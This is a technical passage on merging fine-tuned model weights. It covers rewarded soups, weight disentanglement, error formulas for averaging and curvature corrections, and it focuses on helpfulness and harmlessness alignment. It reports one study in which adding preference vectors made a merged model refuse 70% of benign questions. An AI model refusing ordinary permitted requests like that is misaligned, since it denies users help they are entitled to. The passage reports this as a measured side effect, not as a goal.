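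Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also write weight disentanglement as a sum of functions, one per task, each of which is zero outside its task's inputs. The two versions are equivalent when the tasks' inputs don't overlap. On a shared prompt, the sum is a weaker requirement, because both vectors may change the output as long as their effects add without interacting. This is closer to what a soup requires, but the outputs average exactly only if each effect is also proportional to its coefficient, as in a linear model. If each effect instead grows with the square of its coefficient, the 50:50 average gets a quarter of each change rather than half.

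By contrast, the same-inputs theorem for least squares depends on the overlap that disentanglement rules out, because shared inputs give the rewards equal curvature.

### Separate prompts and a front with one point

Suppose instead that the two rewards use separate prompts, with the harmlessness reward and its KL penalty computed only on harmful requests, and the helpfulness reward and its penalty only on ordinary ones. If the network is disentangled, the model $\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2$ answers ordinary requests exactly as the helpfulness model does and harmful requests exactly as the harmlessness model does. It therefore matches each model's score on that model's own reward. If those scores are the best achievable, the Pareto front is a single point and the same model is optimal for every preference $\mu$.

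A rewarded soup does not reach that point. With coefficients $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the averaged model behaves like $\theta_0+\lambda\tau_1$ on ordinary requests and like $\theta_0+(1-\lambda)\tau_2$ on harmful ones, so it applies both edits at less than full strength. An equal average of eight models applies each edit at one-eighth strength. For two quadratic rewards, this is the worst case described earlier, in which the 50:50 average loses a quarter of each reward's gain.

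In fact, quadratic rewards cannot combine disentanglement with exact interpolation. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be their curvature matrices. Disentanglement makes each reward flat along the other's task vector, so $A_1\tau_2=0$ and $A_2\tau_1=0$. Glasmachers' condition for exact interpolation is $A_2\delta=c\,A_1\delta$ with $c>0$ and $\delta=\tau_2-\tau_1$, which here becomes

$$A_2\tau_2=-c\,A_1\tau_1 .$$

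Multiplying both sides by $\tau_1^\top$ makes the left side zero, because $A_2\tau_1=0$. Hence $\tau_1^\top A_1\tau_1=0$, so the first task vector does not improve even its own reward.

The soup's scores can hide this. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, helpfulness rises and harmlessness falls along a curve that bulges outward like a real Pareto front, even though the trade-off exists only because the coefficients must sum to 1. Xie and colleagues found outward-bulging curves for helpfulness and harmlessness when they merged value models, which are networks that steer another model's choice of tokens. Such a curve could come from conflicting rewards or from two edits diluted by averaging. Two checks would help distinguish these causes. Under disentanglement, the harmlessness model is exactly as helpful as the starting model, and adding both vectors at full strength beats every average.

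Xie and colleagues also extrapolate their merged policies further from the starting weights. Doubling a 50:50 soup's distance from those weights gives exactly $\theta_0+\tau_1+\tau_2$. If extrapolation improves the policy, it may therefore mean that the developer should have added the edits instead of averaging them.

### Objectives that overlap in part

Real objectives usually lie between these cases. Harmlessness matters most for harmful requests and helpfulness for ordinary ones, while both matter for borderline requests, such as questions about dangerous drug doses. Disentanglement then arguably explains at least part of a soup's success.

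A model with three weights illustrates the effect of overlapping prompts. The weights all start at 0 and set the model's outputs on ordinary, harmful and borderline requests, in that order. Helpfulness is highest when the output is 1 on ordinary and borderline requests. Harmlessness is highest when the output is 1 on harmful requests and $-1$ on borderline ones. Each reward is minus the average squared error over the requests it covers, of which a share $s$ are borderline. The task vectors are $(1,0,1)$ for helpfulness and $(0,1,-1)$ for harmlessness.

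The table gives the weighted loss for a user who puts 70% of the weight on helpfulness. The starting model's loss is always 1.

| Borderline share $s$ | Weighted training | Adding at full strength | Averaging 70:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 20% | 0.168 | 0.200 | 0.336 |
| 50% | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0.525 |
| 80% | 0.672 | 0.800 | 0.714 |
| 100% | 0.840 | 1.000 | 0.840 |

Averaging is exact when every request is borderline, and it beats adding only when more than about 57% of requests are. When 20% are borderline, the best coefficients are about 1.07 and 0.85, with a loss of 0.183. No soup can use these coefficients, because they sum to almost 2 and a soup's must sum to 1.

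Partial disentanglement thus lets a developer apply both edits at nearly full strength on prompts where the objectives don't overlap. It also shrinks the Pareto front, since only borderline requests involve a trade-off. But it doesn't show how to make that trade-off well, so interpolation on those requests still needs a separate justification, such as shared curvature.

Experiments on language models suggest a good deal of overlap. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which people judged responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. For each objective, they trained one model on the rankings and another on the reversed rankings, and took the difference between the two models' weights as a "preference vector". They added both vectors to the starting model at full strength. The table compares the results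 for Llama-3.1-8B with those of a 50:50 soup.

| Merged model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal rate on benign questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, trained with PPO | 1.81 | 5.57 | 19% |
| Added vectors, trained with PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 70% |
| Added vectors, trained with DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% |

With PPO, adding the preference vectors gave higher scores on both rewards than averaging the weights, as one would expect if the soup had under-applied the edits. But the model produced by adding refused most benign questions, a serious side effect that the reward scores didn't reflect. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adding, because each preference vector includes the change from a reversed model too.

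Adding more vectors changed the scores on earlier objectives. On Llama-3.2-3B, a third vector, for psychologically supportive replies, lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.04 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91. A vector for honesty instead raised helpfulness to 2.27. Disentangled vectors for separate prompts would have left both scores unchanged. Liang and colleagues attribute the mild trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness to partial agreement between the objectives, and the two vectors did have a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.40. This explanation differs from disentanglement, under which neither vector would affect the other's objective.

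Separate prompts would not guarantee disentanglement either. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for weight directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. The main directions of the models' alignment training made later fine-tuning more effective whether it taught mathematics or harmful behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned on mathematics data mixed with 20% harmful examples and then removed the alignment directions from the weight change, both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell. They did not measure disentanglement error, but their results make it unlikely that a harmlessness edit would be orthogonal to the gradients on all ordinary requests.

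The choice of test prompts can conceal such interference. For example, *OrthAlign* (2025) uses orthogonal subspaces to keep alignment objectives from interfering with each other, but it measures harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. That score does not measure whether the harmlessness edit also makes the model refuse ordinary requests.

### How to produce disentanglement

Pre-training seems to be necessary, but *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) notes that nobody yet understands how the data and training algorithm contribute. Most practical work therefore changes the fine-tuning.

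Jin and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention modules, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. The merged ViT-B/32 reached 78.4% accuracy on the eight image tasks, compared with 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 76.3% for tangent-space fine-tuning. On seven language tasks, Flan-T5-base averaged 85.3% with attention-only fine-tuning, 73.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 77.8% with tangent-space fine-tuning. Attention-only training took about 10 minutes, compared with 41 in the tangent space.

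Jin and colleagues explain the gains by showing that attention-only fine-tuning stays closer to the network's linear expansion. The random networks show that this closeness isn't sufficient for disentanglement, although Jin and colleagues treat it as sufficient. A tuned coefficient can also conceal interference, as Porrello and colleagues showed in a comparison published in February 2026. The table gives the accuracy of merged ViT-B/32 models on the same eight tasks, where the starting model scores 48.4% and separate fine-tuned models average 90.9%.

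| Fine-tuning method | All coefficients equal to 1 | Best shared coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% |
| Attention only | 22.5% | 78.2% |
| Attention only, with TAK | 60.3% | 83.1% |
| Tangent space | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| Tangent space, with TAK | 85.8% | 86.0% |

At full strength, ordinary and attention-only task vectors interfered so much that the merged models did worse than the starting model.

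TAK is Porrello and colleagues' own method. In a linear model, adding $\alpha_j\tau_j$ changes the outputs on task $t$'s inputs by an average squared amount of

$$\alpha_j^2\,\tau_j^\top G_t\tau_j,$$

where $G_t$ is the average of $J(x)J(x)^\top$ over those inputs. TAK penalizes this quantity while training $\tau_j$. Because $G_t$ is also the curvature of the squared error on task $t$, up to a constant factor, the penalty pushes each task vector into directions in which the other tasks' losses are flat.

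The full matrix is too large to compute, so developers approximate it layer by layer with products of two small matrices and share this approximation instead of their data. Estimating it for all eight image tasks took about four minutes, using 128 images per task. On these tasks, TAK slightly outperformed τJp, a method that uses the other tasks' data. On six language tasks with T5-base, TAK scored 78.7%, compared with 76.9% for tangent-space fine-tuning alone and 81.3% for τJp.

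In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed that disentanglement is caused by task-feature specialization, meaning that different tasks depend on different internal features of the network. In the linear approximation, they prove that specialization implies disentanglement and derive that the weight columns used for different tasks are orthogonal. In a pre-trained CLIP ViT-B/16, the angles between columns cluster around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence for their explanation, though, because random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and random networks are not disentangled.

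Because real tasks share features, OrthoReg shapes the fine-tuning instead. It penalizes each layer's weight change $\Delta W$ by $\|\Delta W^\top\Delta W-I\|_F^2$, which pushes the columns of $\Delta W$ to be orthogonal and of unit length. Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning raised merged accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4% for ViT-B/32 and from 84.1% to 88.2% for ViT-L/14. Combining it with attention-only fine-tuning gave the paper's best results, 80.9% and 90.4%.

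For ViT-L/14 with ordinary fine-tuning, the merged model's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 100.1% of single-task accuracy, which Liu and colleagues interpret as almost no interference. Some of this rise comes from weaker single-task models. Dividing the merged model's accuracy by these percentages suggests that single-task accuracy fell from about 94% to 88% for ViT-L/14, and the same calculation for ViT-B/32 suggests a fall from about 91% to 78%.

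Their proof also assumes that the gradient for a typical input points along its task's vector. Without this, orthogonal task vectors can still interfere. If one task has two inputs with gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, raising both outputs equally gives a task vector along $(1,0)$. A second task vector, $(0,1)$, is orthogonal to it but raises one of the first task's outputs by 1 and lowers the other by 1.

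These methods are designed for tasks with separate inputs. If a developer applied TAK to two rewards on the same prompts, $G_t$ would be computed from the prompts each model was training on, so the penalty would restrict the edit itself. Like a KL penalty, it would add the same curvature to both rewards, which would make averaging more accurate without separating the edits.

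## Error formula and counterexamples for nonlinear networks

The conditions given so far for exact interpolation assume that the rewards are quadratic or that the model's outputs are linear in its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning satisfies neither assumption exactly. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the averaging error that requires neither assumption.

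### An exact formula for the averaging error

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss for reward $i$, such as the reward with its sign reversed. Suppose every run starts from the weights $\theta_0$ and pays the same quadratic penalty for leaving them. The single-reward model $\theta_i$ then minimizes

$$\ell_i(\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H_0(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $H_0$ is a positive-definite matrix. Weighted training minimizes $\sum_i\mu_i\ell_i$ plus the same penalty and produces the weights $\theta^*$. The gradient is zero at the end of each run, so

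$$H_0(\theta_i-\theta_0)=-\nabla\ell_i(\theta_i),\qquad H_0(\theta^*-\theta_0)=-\sum_i\mu_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*).$$

Multiplying the first equation by $\mu_i$, adding over the rewards and subtracting the result from the second equation gives

$$\theta^*-\sum_i\mu_i\theta_i=-H_0^{-1}\sum_i\mu_i\big[\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)-\nabla\ell_i(\theta_i)\big].$$

Each bracket is a gradient mismatch, which is the change in one loss's gradient between the model trained on that loss and the jointly trained model. Interpolation with $\lambda=\mu$ gives $\theta^*$ if and only if the weighted mismatches sum to zero.

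The derivation uses only the fact that the gradients are zero, so it holds for losses of any shape and at local minima too. A KL penalty is not exactly quadratic in the weights, but one can set $H_0=\beta F$, where $F$ is the reference model's Fisher matrix (assumed invertible), and include the rest of the penalty in each $\ell_i$.

Two earlier results follow immediately. If the losses are linear, their gradients are constant and every mismatch is zero, which is the case of linear rewards under a KL penalty. If the losses are quadratic with the same Hessian $A$, the mismatch for reward $i$ is $A(\theta^*-\theta_i)$, and the formula becomes

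$$(H_0+A)\Big(\theta^*-\sum_i\mu_i\theta_i\Big)=0 .$$

The error is therefore zero whenever $H_0+A$ is positive definite. The individual mismatches can still be large because they cancel, so a large mismatch on one reward does not by itself show that the average is poor.

As an example outside the quadratic theory, suppose a single weight starts at 0 with $H_0=1$, the first loss has gradient $-1$ everywhere, and the second has gradient $\theta^3+2$. Training on each reward separately gives weights of $1$ and $-1$, which average to 0, while weighted training at equal preferences gives $-0.453$. The mismatch is 0 for the first loss and 0.907 for the second, so the error is $-0.907/2 \approx -0.453$.

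A coefficient of 0.73 on the second model would remove this error, so interpolation still covers the optimum in this example, but the coefficient is miscalibrated. When a network has many weights, changing the coefficients can correct only the part of the error that lies along the differences between the single-reward models. The formula can't predict the error in advance because its right-hand side contains $\theta^*$, which can be found only by training on the weighted reward.

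### Correcting the error with curvature estimates

Daheim and colleagues turn the formula into a merging method by approximating the unknown gradient:

$$\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)\approx\nabla\ell_i(\theta_i)+H_i(\theta^*-\theta_i),$$

where $H_i$ is the Hessian of $\ell_i$ at $\theta_i$. Solving for $\theta^*$, with preferences that sum to 1, gives

$$\hat\theta=\Big(H_0+\sum_i\mu_iH_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i\mu_i(H_0+H_i)\,\theta_i .$$

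This is the matrix-weighted average from the quadratic theory, with the penalty's curvature added to each reward's. Plain averaging corresponds to $H_i=0$, where all the curvature comes from the penalty. Fisher merging corresponds to $H_0=0$, which ignores the penalty.

In the one-weight example, $H_1=0$ and $H_2=3$, so the corrected model is at $-0.6$. It overshoots because the second loss is more sharply curved at the model fine-tuned on it than near the optimum. The correction still reduces the shortfall in the weighted objective from 0.119 to 0.015.

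Daheim and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, a language model. They first trained it to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then fine-tuned it separately on four other sentiment datasets. They approximated each Hessian by the squared gradients of individual weights. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Joint training on all the data | 95.0% |
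| Plain averaging | 94.1% |
| Fisher averaging | 94.3% |
| Adding task vectors at full strength | 91.8% |
| Adding task vectors, coefficient tuned on test data | 94.4% |
| Curvature-corrected merging | 94.5% |

The largest gain, 2.7 points, is over adding task vectors at full strength, which is not interpolation because the coefficients sum to more than 1. The relevant comparison for a model soup is plain averaging, which was 0.9 points below joint training. The correction recovered 0.4 points of that gap. Merged models with a larger gradient mismatch also had higher test error, which is consistent with the formula.

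Numerical details can matter more than the choice of method. In Fisher averaging, adding about $10^{-10}$ to the curvature estimates gave accuracies several points higher than replacing every estimate below $10^{-6}$ with $10^{-6}$.

The correction also helped when the researchers subtracted a task vector to remove unwanted behaviour. They trained a 780-million-parameter dialogue model further on invented facts and then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. The hallucination rate, as measured by an automatic critic, fell from 31.5% to 11.8% with plain subtraction and to 8.8% with the correction, with a small loss of fluency.

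### A network for which no average is optimal

Shi and colleagues prove that averaging the weights of single-reward models can fail to produce the jointly trained policy, whatever coefficients are used, even if each model is exactly optimal under a KL penalty. The error formula alone does not settle this question.

Their network has a constant input of 1, three hidden units and three outputs, which are the logits of three possible responses. The logits are $W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, where $a$ is the vector of first-layer weights, $W$ is the matrix of second-layer weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Reward $i$ is 1 for response $i$ and 0 for the others. The reference policy makes all three responses equally likely, and $\beta=1$.

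The optimal policy for reward $i$ has a logit of 1 for response $i$ and 0 for the rest. Shi and colleagues represent these policies with the weights

$$a_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and likewise for the third reward, so each model uses a different hidden unit. In the averaged network, the first layer is $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3)$ and the second is a diagonal matrix with the same entries. The logits are therefore $(\lambda_1^2,\lambda_2^2,\lambda_3^2)$.

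For a user with preferences $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, the optimal logits are $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. Adding the same number $t$ to all of them leaves the policy unchanged, so an averaged model is optimal if

$$\lambda_1=\sqrt t,\qquad\lambda_2=\sqrt{t+\tfrac13},\qquad\lambda_3=\sqrt{t+\tfrac23}$$

for some $t\ge0$. But these three numbers add up to at least $0.58+0.82=1.39$, and interpolation coefficients must sum to 1. No average is optimal.

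The table shows the resulting shortfall, which by the KL identity is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model's policy to the optimal one.

| Model | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 0.230 | 0.321 | 0.448 | 0 |
| Average with $\lambda=\mu$ | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.424 | 0.0047 |
| Best average, $\lambda\approx(0,0.31,0.69)$ | 0.269 | 0.295 | 0.436 | 0.0043 |

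Interpolation is not exact here, but the best average still achieves 88% of the optimum's 0.037 improvement over the reference policy.

The failure also depends on the weights chosen to represent each policy. Suppose all three models use the first hidden unit instead, with $a=(1,0,0)$, and the first columns of their $W$ matrices are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ respectively. The three policies are the same as before, because only the order of the hidden units has changed. Averaging now gives the logits $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\lambda_3)$, so $\lambda=\mu$ is exactly optimal for every preference.

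The theorem therefore shows that optimal training under a shared KL penalty does not guarantee coverage for every network and every choice of weights. It doesn't show that fine-tuning typically finds weights that average badly, and it doesn't require the three models to be reachable from a common starting point. The obvious starting point, with every weight at zero, gives the uniform reference policy, but all the gradients are zero there, so gradient descent would never change the weights.

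*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain et al., 2026) gives the same proof with the same matrices and preferences, so it adds no independent evidence. It also applies the conclusion to methods such as MODPO, which trains a new model for each preference. The theorem concerns averages of weights, so it does not apply to such methods.

### Penalties other than KL

Shi and colleagues extend the result to many other ways of penalizing departures from the reference model. An f-divergence has the form

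$$\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The usual KL penalty corresponds to $f(x)=x\log x$. Some f-divergences, such as total variation, let the optimal policy give a response zero probability. The single-reward policies may then contain too little information to identify the best compromise, as in the earlier example without a penalty.

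For most of the remaining penalties, the counterexample is a network whose logits are linear in its weights. Averaging the weights averages the log-probabilities, which is the right way to combine policies only under the usual KL penalty.

Reversing the KL divergence, with $f(x)=-\log x$, gives a simple example. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, reward 1 scores the first response one point above the others, and reward 2 does the same for the second. With $\beta=2/3$, the optimal policies are $(0.67,0.17,0.17)$ for reward 1 and $(0.17,0.67,0.17)$ for reward 2. Their 50:50 average in weight space is $(0.400,0.400,0.200)$, while the optimum for equal preferences is $(0.395,0.395,0.209)$. Any other coefficients would make the first two responses unequally likely, so no average is optimal, although the difference is again small.

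### Symmetries and the shared starting point

In the network with three hidden units, averaging went wrong because equivalent networks can have very different weights. Large networks have many such symmetries.

One example is in the attention layers of a transformer. Each attention head computes a query $W_Qx$ and a key $W_Kx'$ for two positions in the text, and their dot product determines how much one position draws on the other. Reversing the signs of both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ leaves every dot product unchanged. But if we average a head with its sign-reversed copy, giving the copy a coefficient of $\lambda$, both matrices are multiplied by $1-2\lambda$ and the dot products by $(1-2\lambda)^2$. At $\lambda=0.25$ the dot products are a quarter of their original size. At $\lambda=0.5$ they are zero, and the head gives all positions equal weight.

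Shi and colleagues tested this on two T5-Large models fine-tuned for relevance and factuality. A rewarded soup of the models as trained performed about as well as combining their output probabilities. They then reversed the signs of the queries and keys in the last two layers of one model. This left that model's behaviour unchanged but made the soup noticeably worse.

Reordering hidden units is another symmetry. *Model Merging* notes that a layer with $d$ units has $d!$ equivalent orderings, which for 1,000 units is a number with more than 2,500 digits. Networks that start from different random weights generally end up with different orderings, so developers try to match the networks' units before averaging the weights. One method pairs units that respond similarly to the same data, and another pairs units with similar weights.

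A shared pre-trained starting point mostly avoids these problems. Fine-tuning would have to change a weight matrix by twice its norm to reverse its sign, and would have to change two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length by about 1.4 times their norm to swap their units. Fine-tuning usually changes weights far less, as the small task vectors in the MAP experiments show. *Model Merging* also attributes the good connectivity of fine-tuned models partly to pre-training, which fixes the arrangement of the neurons.

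Starting from the same random weights is less reliable than starting from the same pre-trained model, because linear mode connectivity usually also requires the networks to share the early part of training. Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model have already shared it.

Nonlinearity can still cause error when the fine-tuned models share a starting point. Suppose a model has four weights, all starting at 1, and gives three responses the logits $u_1v_1$, $u_2v_2$ and 0. As before, reward $i$ is 1 for response $i$ and 0 otherwise, with $\beta=1$. Training on the first reward must raise $u_1v_1$ from 1 to 2. Gradient descent updates $u_1$ and $v_1$ equally, so both end at $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, while $u_2$ and $v_2$ end at 1. Training on the second reward swaps the final values of the two pairs.

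At equal preferences, the optimal logits are $(1.5,1.5,0)$, while the 50:50 average has logits $(1.457,1.457,0)$. By symmetry, no other coefficients do better. So a shared start and ordinary gradient descent do not guarantee coverage either, though the average here loses only about 0.6% of the available improvement.

When models are fine-tuned from the same starting weights, the error of the average grows as fine-tuning moves the weights further. With $\beta=0.1$, the best compromise raises each of the first two logits by 5, while the average raises them by 3.66. Without shared starting weights, symmetry can make the average perform badly even when the models behave identically.

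### Averaging the factors of low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can bring the symmetry problem back. The addition that LoRA trains for each weight matrix is a product $BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. For two adapters, a developer can average the products, giving $\lambda_1B_1A_1+\lambda_2B_2A_2$, or average the factors first and then multiply:

$$(\lambda_1B_1+\lambda_2B_2)(\lambda_1A_1+\lambda_2A_2)=\lambda_1^2B_1A_1+\lambda_2^2B_2A_2+\lambda_1\lambda_2(B_1A_2+B_2A_1).$$

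Averaging the factors weakens each adapter and adds the cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, which neither training run produced. Subtracting this from the average of the products gives a compact expression for the difference:

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2).$$

For example, let $B_1A_1$ have a single 1 in the top-left corner of a two-by-two matrix, with $B_1=(1,0)^\top$ and $A_1=(1,0)$. Let $B_2=(0,1)^\top$ and $A_2=(0,1)$, so that $B_2A_2$ has a 1 in the bottom-right corner. At equal coefficients, the two methods give

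$$\text{products: }\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{factors: }\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Doubling the second matrix would correct the diagonal but also double the unwanted entries.

The factors have a sign symmetry too, since $(-B)(-A)=BA$. Two adapters that make the same change to the network can therefore cancel when a developer averages their factors.

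A shared base model doesn't prevent this, because the adapters are new weights. LoRA normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. If each run draws its own $A$, the adapters do not share a starting point even though the models do. Using the same initial $A$ in each run keeps $A_1-A_2$ small when training changes $A$ only slightly, and freezing that shared $A$ makes the two ways of averaging identical.

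Averaging the products avoids the problem. The developer can add the result to the base model's weights, so the merged network is no larger, or keep it as a separate adapter by placing $\lambda_1B_1$ and $\lambda_2B_2$ side by side and stacking $A_1$ on top of $A_2$, which doubles the adapter's rank.

The higher rank complicates comparisons with weighted training. In the example, the average of the products has rank 2, so no rank-1 adapter can represent it. A soup of adapters may therefore outperform weighted training at the original rank simply because the soup has more capacity.

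### Disagreement between objectives in general merging theory

Recent theories of merging try to cover nonlinear networks without analysing particular symmetries. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) bound how far an averaged model's expected loss on new data can exceed the lowest training loss, averaged over the tasks, that any single set of weights achieves. The averaging coefficients must be non-negative and sum to 1, as in a soup. The bound assumes that the losses are smooth, but it does not require the networks to be linear.

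The bound increases with the disagreement between tasks, measured by $\zeta_i^2$, an upper limit on the squared distance between task $i$'s gradient and the average gradient. One term multiplies this disagreement by roughly the number of fine-tuning steps, which is consistent with the observation that models trained for too long on their own tasks can merge badly.

However, an upper bound can't show that disagreement causes failure, and quadratic rewards with equal curvature are a case where it doesn't. The bound also applies only to the equally weighted average of the tasks, so it doesn't determine whether the averaged models cover a Pareto front.

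Li and colleagues compared the bound with merged image classifiers trained on up to 20 tasks. As they raised the number of fine-tuning steps from 1,000 to 4,000, the loss rose for some merged ResNets and fell for others. They attribute this to each network having its own best number of steps. The comparison is a weak test of the bound because the bound allows either trend.

The "non-linear" methods in the paper are merging rules such as TIES and DARE, which remove some of the weight changes before averaging. The paper argues that TIES reduces disagreement by dropping changes whose signs conflict. But $\zeta_i^2$ describes the gradients of the tasks' losses, which editing the task vectors afterwards does not change. The paper substitutes variation among task vectors for variation among gradients without proving that the two are interchangeable.

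*Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis from May 2026, describes the start of training more precisely. After one step of gradient descent on all the data, with learning rate $\eta$, each task vector is $-\eta$ times the gradient of its loss at $\theta_0$. The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the same weighted sum of their gradients, so averaging with $\lambda=\mu$ gives exactly the weights that one step of joint training would reach. This is true for any network, including nonlinear ones, however much the objectives conflict. The thesis shows that with further passes over the data, task vectors deviate from scaled gradients by an amount of order $\eta^2$ that depends on curvature.

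Expanding the second step shows what matters for a soup of two models. Let $g_i$ and $H_i$ be the gradient and Hessian of each loss at $\theta_0$. After two steps, the jointly trained weights minus the averaged weights are, to leading order,

$$-\eta^2\mu_1\mu_2(H_1-H_2)(g_1-g_2).$$

Disagreement between the gradients is harmless at this order if the curvatures match. A difference in curvature is equally harmless if the gradients agree.

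The earlier one-weight rewards $-\theta^2$ and $-4(\theta-1)^2$ illustrate this. Starting from $\theta=-1$ with $\eta=0.05$ and equal preferences, the averaged weight and the jointly trained weight are both $-0.55$ after one step. After two steps, the averaged weight is $-0.265$ and the jointly trained weight is $-0.2125$. Their difference of $0.0525$ matches the formula exactly, and it grows to $0.3$ at convergence.

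Real fine-tuning takes many steps, usually with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, so the exact result for the first step guarantees nothing about a finished model. One of the field's open problems listed in *Model Merging* is to develop a theory that predicts which models will merge well.

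## Which assumptions RLHF training breaks

The exact results assume that every run reaches its optimum, that the rewards are quadratic or exactly representable, and that all runs use the same settings. RLHF violates each of these assumptions to some degree. Some violations are harmless, some only change which coefficients are best, and a few prevent any average of the weights from achieving the best compromise between rewards.

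### Runs that stop early

Ramé and colleagues assume in their quadratic analysis that each run reaches its global optimum, but RLHF runs often don't. According to *WARP*, practitioners typically stop early and choose whichever point on the training path suits their purpose.

If the rewards have equal curvature, stopping early does no harm. Let reward $i$ peak at $\theta_i$ with curvature matrix $A$, and let every run start at $\theta_0$ and follow plain gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$. Each step multiplies the displacement from the peak by $B=I-2\eta A$, so after $t$ steps

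$$\theta_i^{(t)}=\theta_i+B^t(\theta_0-\theta_i).$$

The matrix $B$ is the same for every reward. Averaging the runs therefore gives

$$\sum_i\mu_i\theta_i^{(t)}=\bar\theta+B^t(\theta_0-\bar\theta),\qquad \bar\theta=\sum_i\mu_i\theta_i .$$

The weighted reward also has curvature matrix $A$ and peaks at $\bar\theta$, so weighted training reaches exactly these weights after $t$ steps. Interpolation with $\lambda=\mu$ therefore matches weighted training at every step, not only at convergence. This would also hold with momentum or a changing learning rate, as long as all the runs share the same schedule, because the steps would still be linear in the gradients.

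The stopped models are also exact optima of a slightly different objective. If the learning rate is small enough, $\theta_i^{(t)}$ maximizes reward $i$ minus the penalty $(\theta-\theta_0)^\top P_t(\theta-\theta_0)$, where

$$P_t=AB^t(I-B^t)^{-1}.$$

The penalty from early stopping doesn't depend on where the reward peaks, so, like a KL penalty, it adds the same curvature to every reward.

Proportional curvature does not guarantee this result if training stops before convergence. Suppose training on the earlier one-weight rewards, $-\theta^2$ and $-4(\theta-1)^2$, starts at $-1$ with a learning rate of 0.05 and equal preferences. The coefficient on the second model that reproduces weighted training is 0.50 after one step, 0.67 after five and 0.78 after ten, and it approaches 0.80 at convergence. If the model also has a second weight in which both rewards are a tenth as sharply curved, that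 weight needs a coefficient of 0.53 after ten steps, while the first needs 0.78. No single coefficient therefore reproduces the weighted run after ten steps, although 0.80 would at convergence.

For general losses, the gap between averaging and joint training also depends on curvature, as the earlier two-step expansion showed. In *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on the gap's leading term for feed-forward networks. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs. In their image classification experiments, merging models after one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

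Longer training did not visibly hurt rewarded soups either. Ramé and colleagues doubled the number of epochs, from 2 to 4 for news summaries and from 6 to 12 for image captions.

### Adam's steps are not linear in the gradient

The early-stopping result requires plain gradient steps, but most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. On the first step this leaves only the gradient's sign, so every weight moves up or down by the learning rate $\alpha$.

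The sign of an average can differ from the average of the signs. Suppose a model has two weights, and the two rewards have gradients $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$. At equal preferences the average gradient is $(1,1)$.

| Run | Plain gradient step | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | $\eta(3,-1)$ | $\alpha(1,-1)$ |
| Second reward | $\eta(-1,3)$ | $\alpha(-1,1)$ |
| Average of the two models | $\eta(1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
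| Weighted training | $\eta(1,1)$ | $\alpha(1,1)$ |

After one step of plain gradient descent, averaging the fine-tuned weights gives exactly the same result as training on the weighted reward, for any network. With Adam, the two can differ even after one step. In an example with two weights, training on the weighted reward raises both rewards by $2\alpha$, while the 50:50 average equals the starting weights. Other coefficients don't help, because every average has the form $(s,-s)$ and so raises one reward only by lowering the other.

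Using Adam doesn't invalidate the exact results if every run converges and each penalized reward has only one peak, because the choice of optimizer then doesn't change the final weights. The results therefore cover Adam at convergence and plain gradient descent stopped early, but RLHF usually combines Adam with early stopping.

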